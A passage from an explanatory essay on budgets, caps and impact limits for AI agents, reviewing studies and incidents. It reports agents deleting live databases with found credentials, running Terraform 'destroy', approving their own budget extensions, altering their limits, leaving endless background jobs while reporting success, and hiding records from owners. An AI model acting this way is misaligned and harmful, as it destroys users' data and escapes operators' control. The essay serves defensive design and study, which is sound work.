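The check saves far more actions per lost task when endless tasks are common. If only 20 tasks needed 200 actions and 80 never finished, it would save 13,100 actions and lose two tasks, or 6,550 actions saved for each task lost.

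Checking more often can save too few actions to justify the additional tasks lost. If the software checked every 50 actions and its mistakes were independent, a long task would have to pass three checks to finish, and only 73% would. Compared with a single check, the operator would save about 1,600 more actions but lose about 14 more tasks, a saving of only 116 actions per additional task lost.

### How much do agents' costs vary?

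An operator who could predict the length of each task wouldn't need an adaptive budget, because a fixed cap for each task would be enough. Repeated runs of the same task vary, but usually not enormously. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* reports 2,700 runs of five coding tasks with the Kimi K3 model. With the same instructions and settings, costs typically varied by a factor of 1.34, so roughly two-thirds of runs cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the usual amount. With that spread, the most expensive of four runs would cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to the twofold difference that Bai and colleagues measured.

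Other measurements are similar but have more outliers. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code ten times on each of two versions of 33 tasks. They discarded the 9.7% of runs that were more than 50% above or below the task's median. *TokenCast* (2026) reports a wide spread among repeated GPT-5.4 runs on all four of its benchmarks.

Differences between tasks are harder to predict. Bai and colleagues used problems that came with experts' estimates of how long a person would need, but these estimates only weakly predicted how many tokens an agent would use. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

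A new task's cost can be forecast much more accurately after a trial run than from other tasks alone. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, forecasts based only on other tasks were typically wrong by 161%, while a single trial run costing 11 cents reduced the typical error to 36%. That improved forecast had to be multiplied by 1.9 to cover the average cost in 90% of the settings tested, which varied the wording of the task and how much the model reasoned.

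For work an operator repeats often, a fixed cap somewhat above twice such a forecast may therefore be enough. But the evidence comes from only five tasks, and Kimi K3 solved each of them at least 86% of the time. This evidence doesn't help an operator who mainly worries about tasks that never finish.

### Comparing fixed and adaptive limits directly

*More with Less* (Gao and Peng, 2025) gave three models 100 real software problems, first with no turn limit. One of its comparisons then tested a fixed cap against an adaptive budget. The fixed cap was set at a length that a quarter of the unlimited runs had exceeded. The adaptive budget started at the median length of those runs, and the agent got one extension to the same cap. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, had either 64 turns from the start or 52 turns and then another 12. The models have long since been replaced, but the comparison is still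 unusually direct.

| Model | No limit | Fixed limit | Lower limit with one extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75 solved, $585 | 71 solved, $447 | 70 solved, $387 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 solved, $408 | 65 solved, $129 | 64 solved, $98 |
| GPT 4.1 | 62 solved, $322 | 57 solved, $198 | 59 solved, $174 |

The extension made the runs 12% to 24% cheaper than the fixed limit. The differences in problems solved are small enough to be chance.

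Gao and Peng attribute the saving to the extension giving extra turns only to the tasks that need them, but this can't be the whole explanation. An agent given 64 turns from the start also stops early on an easy task, and every agent that used up its 52 turns got the other 12 with no check on its progress. If the agents had behaved the same way in both versions, the costs would have been the same too.

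The agents probably behaved differently because they saw a reminder after each action of how many turns were left. An agent that expects to stop at 52 turns may work more directly. Gao and Peng describe a case that fits this explanation. With 64 turns, Claude spent more than 30 of them on a complicated test script and never produced a fix. With 52 turns and an extension, it solved the same problem within 64 turns in total. The experiment is therefore better evidence for announcing a low budget than for adapting one.

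Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EET*, tested a tighter version of the turn limit with an extension. Costs fell by 41%, but the share of problems solved fell by 10.7 percentage points. In their own method, the agent instead checks its work after each edit or test. It compares its fix with the record of a similar problem that an agent solved earlier, rates its confidence from 0 to 100, and stops if the rating is high enough. One of the agents they tested, which writes several candidate fixes, also stops when the rating is so low that another attempt looks pointless.

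The adaptive budget cut costs by an average of 32%, but that figure includes an agent on which the turn limit couldn't run. On the four combinations of agent and model where both methods worked, the adaptive budget saved about 26%, and the share of problems solved hardly changed. The turn limit saved more, but the agents solved fewer problems under it.

When Guo and colleagues removed the past records from one agent, which then had to decide when to stop from its confidence alone, its costs fell by 59% but it solved 10.4 percentage points fewer problems. An agent with nothing to compare its work with seems to stop too soon.

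When a budget runs out, an operator can also switch to a different agent. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) used recorded runs to simulate a system that gives every task to a small model first. If the small model fails or runs out of time, a larger one starts the task over. The simulated system used 16.4% less processor time than sending every task to the larger model, with no loss of accuracy. Choosing the model in advance from human difficulty ratings saved 17.9%.

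Zhou and colleagues conclude that a time limit gives most of the benefit of a more elaborate choice. This may overstate how well the time limit works, since it relies on human ratings, which Bai and colleagues found to be a weak guide. But the method uses few resources and suits work that can wait, and the small model's time limit stays fixed throughout.

### What should earn an extension?

The signals available to an adaptive rule differ in what they can show and how they fail.

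| Signal | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Measured progress | More tests pass than 20 actions ago | The agent edits the tests, or makes changes that only look like progress |
| Strain on the affected system | The server responds as quickly as before | The server is healthy but the work is useless |
| Track record | Similar tasks took up to 80 actions | The task is of a new kind |
| Approval | A person reads a summary and agrees | The person is busy, or the summary is too optimistic |

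Strain on a server is a good reason to adjust how fast an agent sends requests, but not how many it sends in total. Google's crawlers send more requests to a site that responds well, but a spider trap on a fast server also responds well. Without a separate limit on total requests, a crawler using this signal would collect useless pages faster.

Setting budgets by track record works better if the rule groups similar tasks, much as IRLbot's STAR method judged each domain separately. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) supports this with evidence from 60 ordinary runs on six software projects. The ten failed runs accounted for 32% of spending, but no single turn limit could have picked them out. Failed runs took 45 turns and successful ones 20 in one project, compared with 36 and 31 in another. Repeated errors didn't identify the failures either, because 36 of the 50 successful runs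 also repeated an error.

The software that Li and colleagues built therefore combines several signals. It sets each project's turn budget somewhat above the length of its longer successful runs. When an agent exceeds the budget or keeps producing errors, a language model reviews its recent actions. If the model classifies the agent as stuck with high confidence, the software first prompts the agent to try something else. It ends the run only if a later review also finds the agent stuck.

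Used alone, this guard saved 7.1% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Claude Opus 4.8. The share of tasks solved rose by 1.5 percentage points with Sonnet and fell by 1.4 with Opus. These savings are modest given how complex the guard is. The software also forces its final stop only when several signs of trouble appear together, so an agent whose work looks healthy could keep running.

### Who decides?

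An agent is a poor judge of whether to extend its own budget. In Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, an agent built on GPT-5.4 had a budget of 50,000 tokens and could see how much was left. It also had a tool for requesting more, which it never used in over 5,000 turns. When the software forced it to decide at the limit, it approved its own extension 97% of the time if approval was the default and 79% of the time if the wording was neutral.

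Ramp Labs then gave the decision to a separate model, which saw the task and a summary of the agent's activity. Six models judged 100 stopped runs, half of which would have succeeded with more tokens. They were right 49% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, so it has an interest in showing that agents need outside control, but these results also count against using a separate model to provide it.

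The best of the six, Claude Opus 4.7, approved 72% of the runs that would have succeeded and 38% of those that would have failed. At those rates, the check in the earlier example would save about 260 actions for each task lost, compared with 250 for the fixed cap and 200 for deciding by coin toss. The more accurate check assumed earlier would save 550, so an operator should measure a check's accuracy before relying on it.

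The models were also easy to mislead. When the prompt included wrong advice from "a colleague", their accuracy fell to between 6% and 52%. An agent's own optimistic progress report could have a similar effect. All six models decided correctly every time once they knew each run's real chance of success, so they could do the arithmetic but lacked good evidence about that chance.

### Limits that refill with time

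An allowance can also refill without anyone judging the agent's progress. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) proposes this for agents that change shared systems ("token" here means an access credential). Malhotra, who works on the team that runs Anthropic's automated testing and code-merging systems, gives the example of an agent that was supposed to delete old computing jobs. One step of its search returned nothing, which removed the filter, so the search matched every job. The agent deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds, affecting some 20 engineers.

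The agent used Malhotra's own credential, which allowed all of those deletions. Removing that permission would have prevented the accident, but a person would then have to carry out every legitimate deletion. Malhotra suggests that an agent's budget should instead depend on how much it can do, how fast, what it can undo by itself, and who will notice.

An allowance that refills over time, like a crawler's token bucket, limits how many disruptive actions the agent can take and how quickly. The agent needs no approval until the allowance runs out. The size depends on the setting, with a larger allowance for the agent's own jobs than for a shared area. After the accident, a neighbouring team capped deletions per hour for each type of resource and each area. People can override the cap, but not from inside an agent's session.

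An agent may act alone when people can notice and undo its mistakes. For example, it may switch a skipped software test back on, because if that is a mistake, the test fails visibly and someone can skip it again. Only a person may skip a test, because skipping one by mistake could let a bug through unnoticed. An alert also tracks the total number of actions. One morning it showed an agent opening far more investigations than usual. Each was reasonable on its own, but there were so many because a single fault had broken dozens of jobs.

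A refilling allowance is a rate limit, so it doesn't bound the total. Malhotra estimates that one would have stopped the deletions after a few tens of jobs. But with a limit of 30 an hour and nobody noticing, the agent could have deleted all 200 jobs in seven hourly batches. The refill is safe only if someone is likely to notice the problem before the next batch, so for overnight work, observation is the most important of his four conditions.

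An agent that could rename itself could get a new allowance, as on Bertram's gateway. To prevent this, the software that Malhotra's team uses attaches the identity from outside the agent, and any jobs the agent starts inherit that identity.

### Limits that rise because someone uses them

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, discovered that a weekend of coding with an agent had cost him $1,000. He had set up a prepaid wallet that charged his card another $1,000 whenever the balance ran out. Many of his staff have spending limits and need approval to exceed them, but he had exempted himself.

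A prepaid wallet works as a fixed cap as long as someone has to decide to refill it. If it refills automatically, the $1,000 determines only how often the card is charged. Jenkins wasn't very worried about the money, and he stopped to look because he happened to check his phone.

Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes an overnight attack on the account of Jesse Davies, an Australian consultant. The attacker, who was not an agent, used a web service that Davies had published months earlier. Google's software signed every request to the service with Davies's key, so the attacker didn't have to steal it. His A$10 budget only triggered an alert, which arrived the next morning.

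The account had a $2,000 limit, but when spending passed $1,000, Google automatically moved it to a higher tier with a limit between $20,000 and $100,000. The bill reached A$25,672.86 (about US$18,400), though Google seems to have since waived it. Tom's Hardware suggests that the automatic upgrade is meant to help growing services. That is a reasonable aim, but heavy use looks the same whether it comes from customers or an attacker.

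If software raises a limit whenever spending reaches half of it, spending never reaches the limit. A $2,000 limit, for example, goes up when spending reaches $1,000, so the limit the customer sees on the screen can't stop any spending.

The same problem arises with less extreme rules. In the example of 1,000 tasks, all 80 long tasks and all 20 endless ones use up their first 50 actions, so reaching that limit doesn't show which tasks could finish with more. A rule that extends all of them once is the same as a fixed cap of 250 actions. If the rule keeps extending them, the 20 endless tasks have no cap. A progress check helps because long tasks pass it 4.5 times as often as endless ones, so 95% of the tasks that get an extension can finish, compared with 80% of those that reached the first limit.

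A cloud provider could wait until a customer has paid a bill at the current level before raising the limit. An attacker can generate a lot of usage overnight, but can't make the victim willingly pay for it.

### An adaptive budget inside a fixed outer cap

The safest arrangement is an adaptive budget inside a fixed cap that nothing in the run can raise. The adaptive rule sets how much of the allowance each task gets, and the cap limits the damage if the rule is wrong. In the example, an endless task that wrongly passes the check still stops at 250.

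The operator should base the outer cap on how much a single task can be allowed to waste. Only someone outside the run who knows what the extra money is for should decide to raise it. If the software raises the cap automatically after enough successful extensions, the cap becomes another budget that refills itself.

A cap on each task isn't enough when there are many tasks. If a broken tool kept all 1,000 tasks from finishing, the adaptive budget would allow 90,000 actions if its check worked and 250,000 if the check passed everything. An operator who expects to use 34,600 actions could also cap the whole batch at 50,000, which would leave room for an unusual day and stop the agent long before it reached 250,000.

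The arrangement still loses some good work. A task that needs 300 actions fails whether or not the check stops it, and the check wrongly stops 8 of the 80 long tasks. The early stopping that Lin and colleagues simulated also lost some good work. If the software saves the state of stopped tasks, a person can rescue some of them.

In the example, the check stops 24 tasks, and reviewing each for five minutes takes two hours. A reviewer who made no mistakes would find the 8 good ones, bringing the total to 980 completed tasks for 35,800 actions. Reviewing all 100 tasks that reach the first limit would take more than eight hours and save only another 800 actions, so it makes sense to let the software approve extensions and have people review the refusals.

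Compared with a plain cap of 250, the two hours of review save 3,200 actions and lose no tasks. If each action costs 5 cents, that saves $160, which may not cover two hours of an engineer's time, so the operator might as well use the plain cap. If each action costs $5, the review saves $16,000.

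## What harm can an agent do within its budget?

A cap of 250 actions limits how long an agent can work, but its first action may do the damage. An agent can do a lot of harm while using few actions, tokens and dollars, for the reasons in the table.

| Gap | Why the count stays low | What covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | One action does all the damage | Permissions, confirmation before irreversible acts, weights by severity |
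| Amplification | Each call stays within its limit, but the calls multiply | A limit on the whole run, and permission to use only trusted tools |
| Aggregation | Each agent stays within its own budget | A budget shared across agents |
| Persistence | The costs arrive after the run has ended | Expiry dates on whatever the agent creates |
| Interruption | The cap stops the work at a bad moment | A reserve for finishing or undoing the work |

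Some agents have also altered the limits set on them, so an agent should never have permission to change its own cap.

### One command can be enough

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The deletion took a single request and nine seconds, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. Any cap that let the agent act at all would have allowed the deletion request.

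The database was on Railway, a cloud platform, and Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and treated the deletion as a reasonable step. It used an access token it had found on the user's computer, and the token covered everything in the account. Railway also offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab admits that the easiest way to get a token produced a broad one. The backups also seemed to be gone, but Railway later recovered all the data.

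Two months earlier, the engineer Alexey Grigorev had lost the systems behind his DataTalks.Club courses, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (alexeyondata). He was using Claude Code to set up a different website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. About an hour after he started, the agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which deleted the course platform, two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later. He had put both projects in one setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had advised him to keep them separate.

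*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects 199 incidents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, in which an agent's own action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Most were demonstrations or tests, but 72 did real-world harm. Of those, 62 involved no attacker, and the most common harm was data loss, with 32 cases. The collection can't show how often agents cause such harm, because it contains only incidents that someone made public.

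The researchers then rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline and gave them to agents running on five recent models. The agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the researchers removed the hazard. The researchers capped the runs at 10 to 26 turns, similar to the default caps in some agent frameworks. The median run took only 3 to 12 turns.

A dollar cap can also act too late. *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped* (tianpan.co, 2026) explains that a gateway that checks spending between model requests doesn't check the tool calls made between those requests. The model may spend most of the money working out what to do, then send an email and confirm a booking for almost nothing. Both actions go through before the next check, so the software needs to check each tool call as well.

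### Permissions and confirmations

The simplest protection is to give the agent no access to the live system. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the credentials for live systems in an account the agent can't use. Grigorev now runs every destructive command himself.

Instructions are much weaker. Wang and colleagues repeated the relevant rule in the user's message for the rebuilt incidents in which each model did harm most often, and the agents still did harm in 67% to 80% of runs. Following each tool result with a warning that named both the hazard and its consequence worked better. This cut harm to 1 run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the rate was still as high as 62% for some other models. Whoever writes such a warning also has to know about the hazard in advance.

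In the same study, agents had to ask a simulated user before an irreversible act. The user approved only what the task called for, and none of the 135 runs with this safeguard caused harm. But GPT-5.6-luna finished only 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any safeguard.

The simulated user also never got tired of approval requests, as real users can. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had switched off approvals because the questions interrupted their work. Even an attentive person can approve a harmful action. Grigorev read the agent's announcement that it would use "destroy", thought it sounded logical, and let it continue. He might have stopped it if the software had shown him a list of what would be deleted.

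An agent that asks for confirmation also has to ask the right person. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent she didn't own to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email setup. It asked her twice to confirm, and went ahead after she approved both times. The agent lost access to its mail, its owner had to reinstall everything, and the secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

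### Tool replies that prolong a run

An agent decides what to do next partly from what its tools return, so whoever controls a tool can make a run longer. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues measured this with six models in a simulator (*Beyond Max Tokens*, 2026). Malicious tools increased the models' output by a factor of 65 to 658, while each reply stayed within its limit of 16,384 tokens. The agents still usually finished the task. With Llama 3.3 on one set of tasks, 96.2% of runs were both much longer and correct, compared with a normal success rate of 98.1%, so an operator who checked only the answers would have noticed little.

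The largest proportional increase was on a very short task, where output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. At $40 per million output tokens, this raises the cost from about a third of a cent to $2.29. Few people would notice the difference on one query, but a service that handles 10,000 such queries a day would pay about $22,900 a day instead of $35.

A limit on each reply still allows a large total if the agent makes many replies. Fifty replies of up to 16,384 tokens each can total 819,200 tokens. A monthly cap is too coarse to help much because, as Microsoft notes in describing its TokenOps system, no single call looks wrong and the bill doesn't show which run was responsible. A token cap on the whole run limits the total directly. In the example, a cap of 5,000 tokens would leave plenty of room for the normal task and limit the cost of output to about 20 cents.

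A tool can lead an agent to make too many calls even when its information is true. In one test in *OverServe* (2026), a tool truthfully reported the status of a background job, and the agent made 42 calls, 8.4 times the normal number. Of these, 38 were to check that status. A separate limit of, say, five status checks would have stopped this early.

Long replies also keep adding to the bill after they arrive, because the model rereads the conversation every round. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) studies this problem. A 10,000-token reply in the fifth round of a 100-round run adds 950,000 input tokens over the remaining rounds.

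Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories, and *Clawdrain* (2026) points out that there is little from agents in actual use. Examples of waste without an attacker are easier to find. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents needlessly exhausted resources in up to 35% of runs.

### Many agents, each within its own budget

Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, at a limited rate, and the company's limit on unrecoverable exposure was $250,000 a day. A sudden rise in a supplier's price made it sensible for every agent to buy at once. No agent broke its own limits, but the company exceeded its daily limit in all 300 simulated runs, by an average factor of 2.4.

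With 1,000 agents the factor was 48. This follows directly from the set-up, since Mohammadi increased the number of agents twentyfold and left the company's limit unchanged. An operator who adds agents therefore has to lower each agent's cap or make all the agents share one cap.

Mohammadi's remedy is a shared budget. Before each order, the software reserves 52% of the order's value, an amount the unrecoverable part should exceed only one time in 20. It refuses any order that would take the total reserved above $250,000, so it can approve orders worth about $480,000 altogether. On average, only a quarter of an order's value was unrecoverable, so the company's exposure settled at about half its limit.

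The shared budget allowed only 14% of the orders prompted by the price rise. A simpler safeguard, which stopped every agent once exposure reached the limit, was no better at keeping exposure within the limit. Exposure ended slightly over the limit when loss data arrived immediately and at 2.2 times the limit when it arrived late. Slow billing data causes the same problem for spending caps.

The reservations can also be too small, because they are calculated as if orders go wrong independently. If one supplier goes bankrupt, all orders with that supplier fail together. Mohammadi considers pricing such connected risks the main unsolved problem.

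Something similar happened outside a simulation in July 2026, when OpenAI ran a security test with tens of thousands of agents in environments that were supposed to be isolated. According to Wang and colleagues, about 1,200 of the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that nobody had assigned to them, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The 1,200 agents averaged about 58 posts each, which would fit within a cap of 100 actions per agent.

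A shared budget covers only one operator's agents. The load from several operators can still add up, as with the crawlers at eBay and Wikimedia. Only the server's owner sees all of that load, so the owner needs to set a limit as well.

A shared resource can also run out because of what an agent receives. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher sent emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes, and after ten of them the owner's email server stopped working. The agents had also agreed to keep a growing record of every conversation with her, and never told their owner. A storage limit for each sender would have counted the incoming files, which a cap on the agents' own actions would have missed.

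### What a run leaves behind

In the same study, 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave. The agents had email, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. When one researcher asked an agent to keep checking for changed files until there were none, it stopped sensibly after about three minutes. She then asked it to monitor a file that would change every time the agent checked it. The agent started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported "Setup Complete!" When asked what would happen with ten files, it correctly listed the resources that would be wasted, but it left both programs running.

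In another test, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents also designed an agent coordination system that nobody had asked for, and one of them scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

The researchers were trying to cause a loop, so the test doesn't show how often loops start by themselves. The low cost is more worrying than the length, because a daily spending cap would never have ended the conversation. Even if all 60,000 tokens were output tokens priced at $40 per million, they would cost $2.40, or about 27 cents a day.

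A rented machine is more expensive to leave running. At 10 cents an hour, it adds 20 cents to a two-hour run but costs $876 if it stays on for a year. A budget that stops counting spending when the run ends includes only the 20 cents.

Agents also leave behind smaller things, such as the unrequested test scripts and drafts that *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* found in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude twice saved notes addressed to "future runs". The notes had no effect because the researchers never reused the folders. If folders were reused, such a note could carry one run's mistake into the next, which would start with a full budget.

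Expiry dates deal with most of this. When an agent creates a machine, an account or a scheduled job, the software can set it to expire at the end of the run unless someone renews it. Credentials should expire the same way. The token in the PocketOS case was long-lived, and Railway's newer connection for AI tools uses short-lived tokens.

Software can only set expiry dates on resources it tracks. It may not detect a background program that an agent starts from the command line, so it helps if the whole virtual machine also has an expiry date. For stored data, the software could cut off the agent's access on the expiry date and leave the deletion to a person, because automatically deleting a database that nobody remembered to renew would repeat the PocketOS accident.

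### Damage from stopping halfway

The DataTalks.Club deletion began after Grigorev moved to a new computer and left behind the file in which Terraform records what already exists. Without it, Terraform began to create everything again. Grigorev saw the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but it had already created some duplicates. While removing them, the agent replaced the current record with the old one, which listed the course platform, and ran "destroy".

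Cancelling the command was reasonable, and a cap could have stopped it at the same point. Either way, somebody had to clean up a half-finished change, and the cleanup was more dangerous than the original job.

An operator can reserve enough budget for the whole job. As a further safeguard, tianpan.co suggests that the software record how to undo each otherwise permanent step before carrying it out. Suppose an agent is moving a customer to a new subscription and reaches its cap after cancelling the old one. The software then uses this record to restore the old subscription, so the customer isn't left without one. Some steps, such as emailing the customer about the change, can't be undone at all, so the agent should leave them until last.

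A file system can hold back an agent's changes until a person accepts them. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe one they built in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. If a run stops halfway, the original files remain intact. The system also shows the agent what each command changed. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with the file system as without it, and interrupted the user less.

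Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was permanent, though this covers only accidents that people reported. Zhong and colleagues' file system can't recall an email or a payment, or make a leaked password secret again.

### Weighting actions by severity

A budget can account for severity by deducting more points for dangerous actions. Suppose an agent has 40 points, and reading uses none, a reversible change uses 1, and an irreversible action uses 50. The agent can read as much as it needs and make up to 40 reversible changes, but it doesn't have enough points for an irreversible action, so it has to ask a person.

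Any weight above 40 would have the same effect. But if the operator raises the budget to 120 because a long task needs more edits, the agent can also carry out two irreversible acts without asking. A separate budget for risk is safer. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, includes one alongside its budgets for tool calls, tokens and time.

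The table follows an agent with 40 points through several actions, based partly on real incidents.

| Action | Points charged | Real effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 300 files | 0 | None | Allowed, 40 points left |
| Edit 25 files that have a version history | 25 | Reversible | Allowed, 15 left |
| Delete a live database, labelled irreversible | 50 | Irreversible | Refused |
| Delete a live database, labelled reversible | 1 | Irreversible | Allowed, 14 left |
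| Run tests that erase live records | 1 | Irreversible | Allowed, 13 left |
| Delete a temporary table | 50 | Harmless | Refused |

The weights stop the deletion if it is labeled correctly, but Railway shows how easily a careful designer could mislabel it. Customers had 48 hours to undo a database deletion made on Railway's website, while a deletion made through its API took effect immediately. A designer who had tried it on the website would have given it a weight of 1, and the agent could have deleted 40 databases. Railway has since added the 48-hour window to the API, so a weight of 50 there would now be too cautious.

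The tests in the table come from Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of a 2025 accident, in which an agent built by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. In the reconstruction, the project's tests used the same database as the live site. When an agent ran them to check its work, it erased 1,206 records with a command that developers use every day.

A harmless action can also look destructive. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* describes two agents that deleted tables on live systems, which did no harm because developers had just created the tables and planned to rebuild them. Frequent false alarms like this encourage people to switch approvals off. Zhong and colleagues found that software can't reliably judge a command by its text, because many commands can delete a file and one command can have many effects.

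Letting the agent choose the weight would probably be worse. Wang and colleagues examined 164 harmful runs by two models, and the agent never named the hazard in its text before acting. In 64 of the runs, a tool had already returned evidence of the hazard. An agent that doesn't recognise a hazard has no reason to give the action a weight of 50 points.

Mohammadi proposes that trusted software set the charge for each action, and that it charge any action it can't classify at the highest rate that might apply. This catches unfamiliar commands but causes more false alarms. It would not catch the tests, because the software would confidently misclassify them.

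### Finer weights and split actions

Reversibility is also a matter of degree. tianpan.co's *The Undo Button Your Agent Assumes Exists* (2026) suggests four levels, starting with actions that anyone can undo completely, instantly and for free. *POLAR* (2026) describes a method that scores an action from 0 to 1 by how far it can be undone in the current situation. A fixed list of weights would not reflect, for example, that a hotel booking might become irreversible when its free cancellation period ends.

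*CASEL* (2026) also takes into account how likely each action is to be wrong. It multiplies that probability by the damage a mistake would do, and adds up the results over the run. A $50,000 payment with a 2% chance of going to the wrong account would count as $1,000 if the money couldn't be recovered. An edit with a 20% chance of being wrong and a repair cost of $5 would count as $1. This separates risky actions from routine ones much better than three fixed weights can, but it requires estimates of both probability and damage for every action, and either estimate can be wrong.

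*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) works out what a budget of this kind can guarantee. For each action, the software deducts the risk it adds compared with a safe alternative, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. If the software never deducts too little and refuses any action that the remaining budget can't cover, the total added risk stays within the budget. The proof therefore depends on the same estimate that a designer could have got wrong on Railway.

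An agent might also avoid a high charge by splitting one large action into small ones. Chen prevents this by basing the charge on the running total. If an action raises the total exposure from *E* to *E* + *d*, it costs

Φ(*E* + *d*) − Φ(*E*),

where Φ is a function that rises with exposure. When the charges are added up, everything cancels except the first and last values, so the number of steps makes no difference. Take Φ(*E*) = *E*², with payments in thousands of dollars. One payment of $10,000 costs 100 points. Ten payments of $1,000 cost 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 19, which is also 100.

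But if each of the ten payments happens in a new session that starts from zero, each adds 1 point and the total is only 10. The running total has to carry over across all of an operator's sessions and subagents, just as a token limit has to keep applying to an agent that changes its name.

Reading uses no points under the simple weights, so an agent could copy a private mailbox or send a website a million requests and still have all 40 points. To prevent this, the operator needs permissions that restrict access to the mailbox, as well as a rate limit and a total cap on requests.

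## Can a budget be set on impact itself?

A severity-weighted budget fails when someone mislabels an action. A budget on impact would limit how much an agent changes the world, whatever actions it uses. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to carry a box across a room and knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route. The designer can penalise broken vases, but can't list everything else the robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore proposed penalising change in general, or giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact.

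### A price or a limit

A penalty and a budget are both defined on a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that learns from rewards. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy.

With a penalty, the designer looks for the policy that maximises

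E[Σ *r*ₜ − λ Σ *I*ₜ].

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, *I*ₜ is the impact at that step, and Σ adds them up over the run. E means the average over all the ways the run could go. λ (lambda) is the amount of reward deducted for each unit of impact.

With a constraint, the designer looks for the policy that maximises

E[Σ *r*ₜ], as long as E[Σ *c*ₜ] ≤ *d*,

where *c*ₜ is the cost at step *t* (here, the impact) and *d* is the budget. This is a constrained Markov decision process.

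Suppose the robot has three plans, with invented figures for reward and impact.

| Plan | Reward | Impact | Score when λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go round the vase | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Knock the vase over | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The robot goes around the vase when the penalty weight λ is between 0.25 and 4. Below 0.25 it knocks the vase over, and above 4 it stays put. But a fixed weight doesn't limit impact if the reward is high enough. If a designer raises the reward for the quickest route from 10 to 17, that route's score at λ = 1 becomes 7, and the robot breaks the vase every time.

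A constraint of *d* = 5 holds however high the reward is, but it limits only the average impact. The robot can earn the most reward by breaking the vase in three runs out of eight and going round it in the other five. Its average impact is then exactly 5, but its impact is 10, twice the budget, in each run where it breaks the vase.

A rare accident can far exceed a budget on average impact. If a clean-up script does no harm in 99 runs out of 100 and deletes 500 needed files in the other, it deletes an average of 5 needed files per run. That average meets a budget of 5, but the bad run deletes 100 times as many. When impact can't be negative, an average of at most *d* guarantees only that the chance of a run with an impact of *k* times *d* or more is at most 1 in *k*. To limit the impact of every run, the software would have to reserve enough of the budget for each action's worst possible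 impact before taking it.

The penalty weight λ and the limit on impact are closely related. At λ = 0.25, going round the vase and breaking it both score 7.5, so the robot is indifferent between them. This value of λ corresponds to a budget of 5. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a designer can use λ in this way to express a constraint.

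Most researchers on side effects have nevertheless preferred penalties. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. A rule against irreversible changes would stop it from breaking any eggs, however much someone wanted the omelette. If irreversible changes are penalized instead, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few seconds saved by breaking a vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

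### What counts as impact?

An obvious measure of impact is the distance between the present state of the world and an earlier one, but that distance depends on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing.

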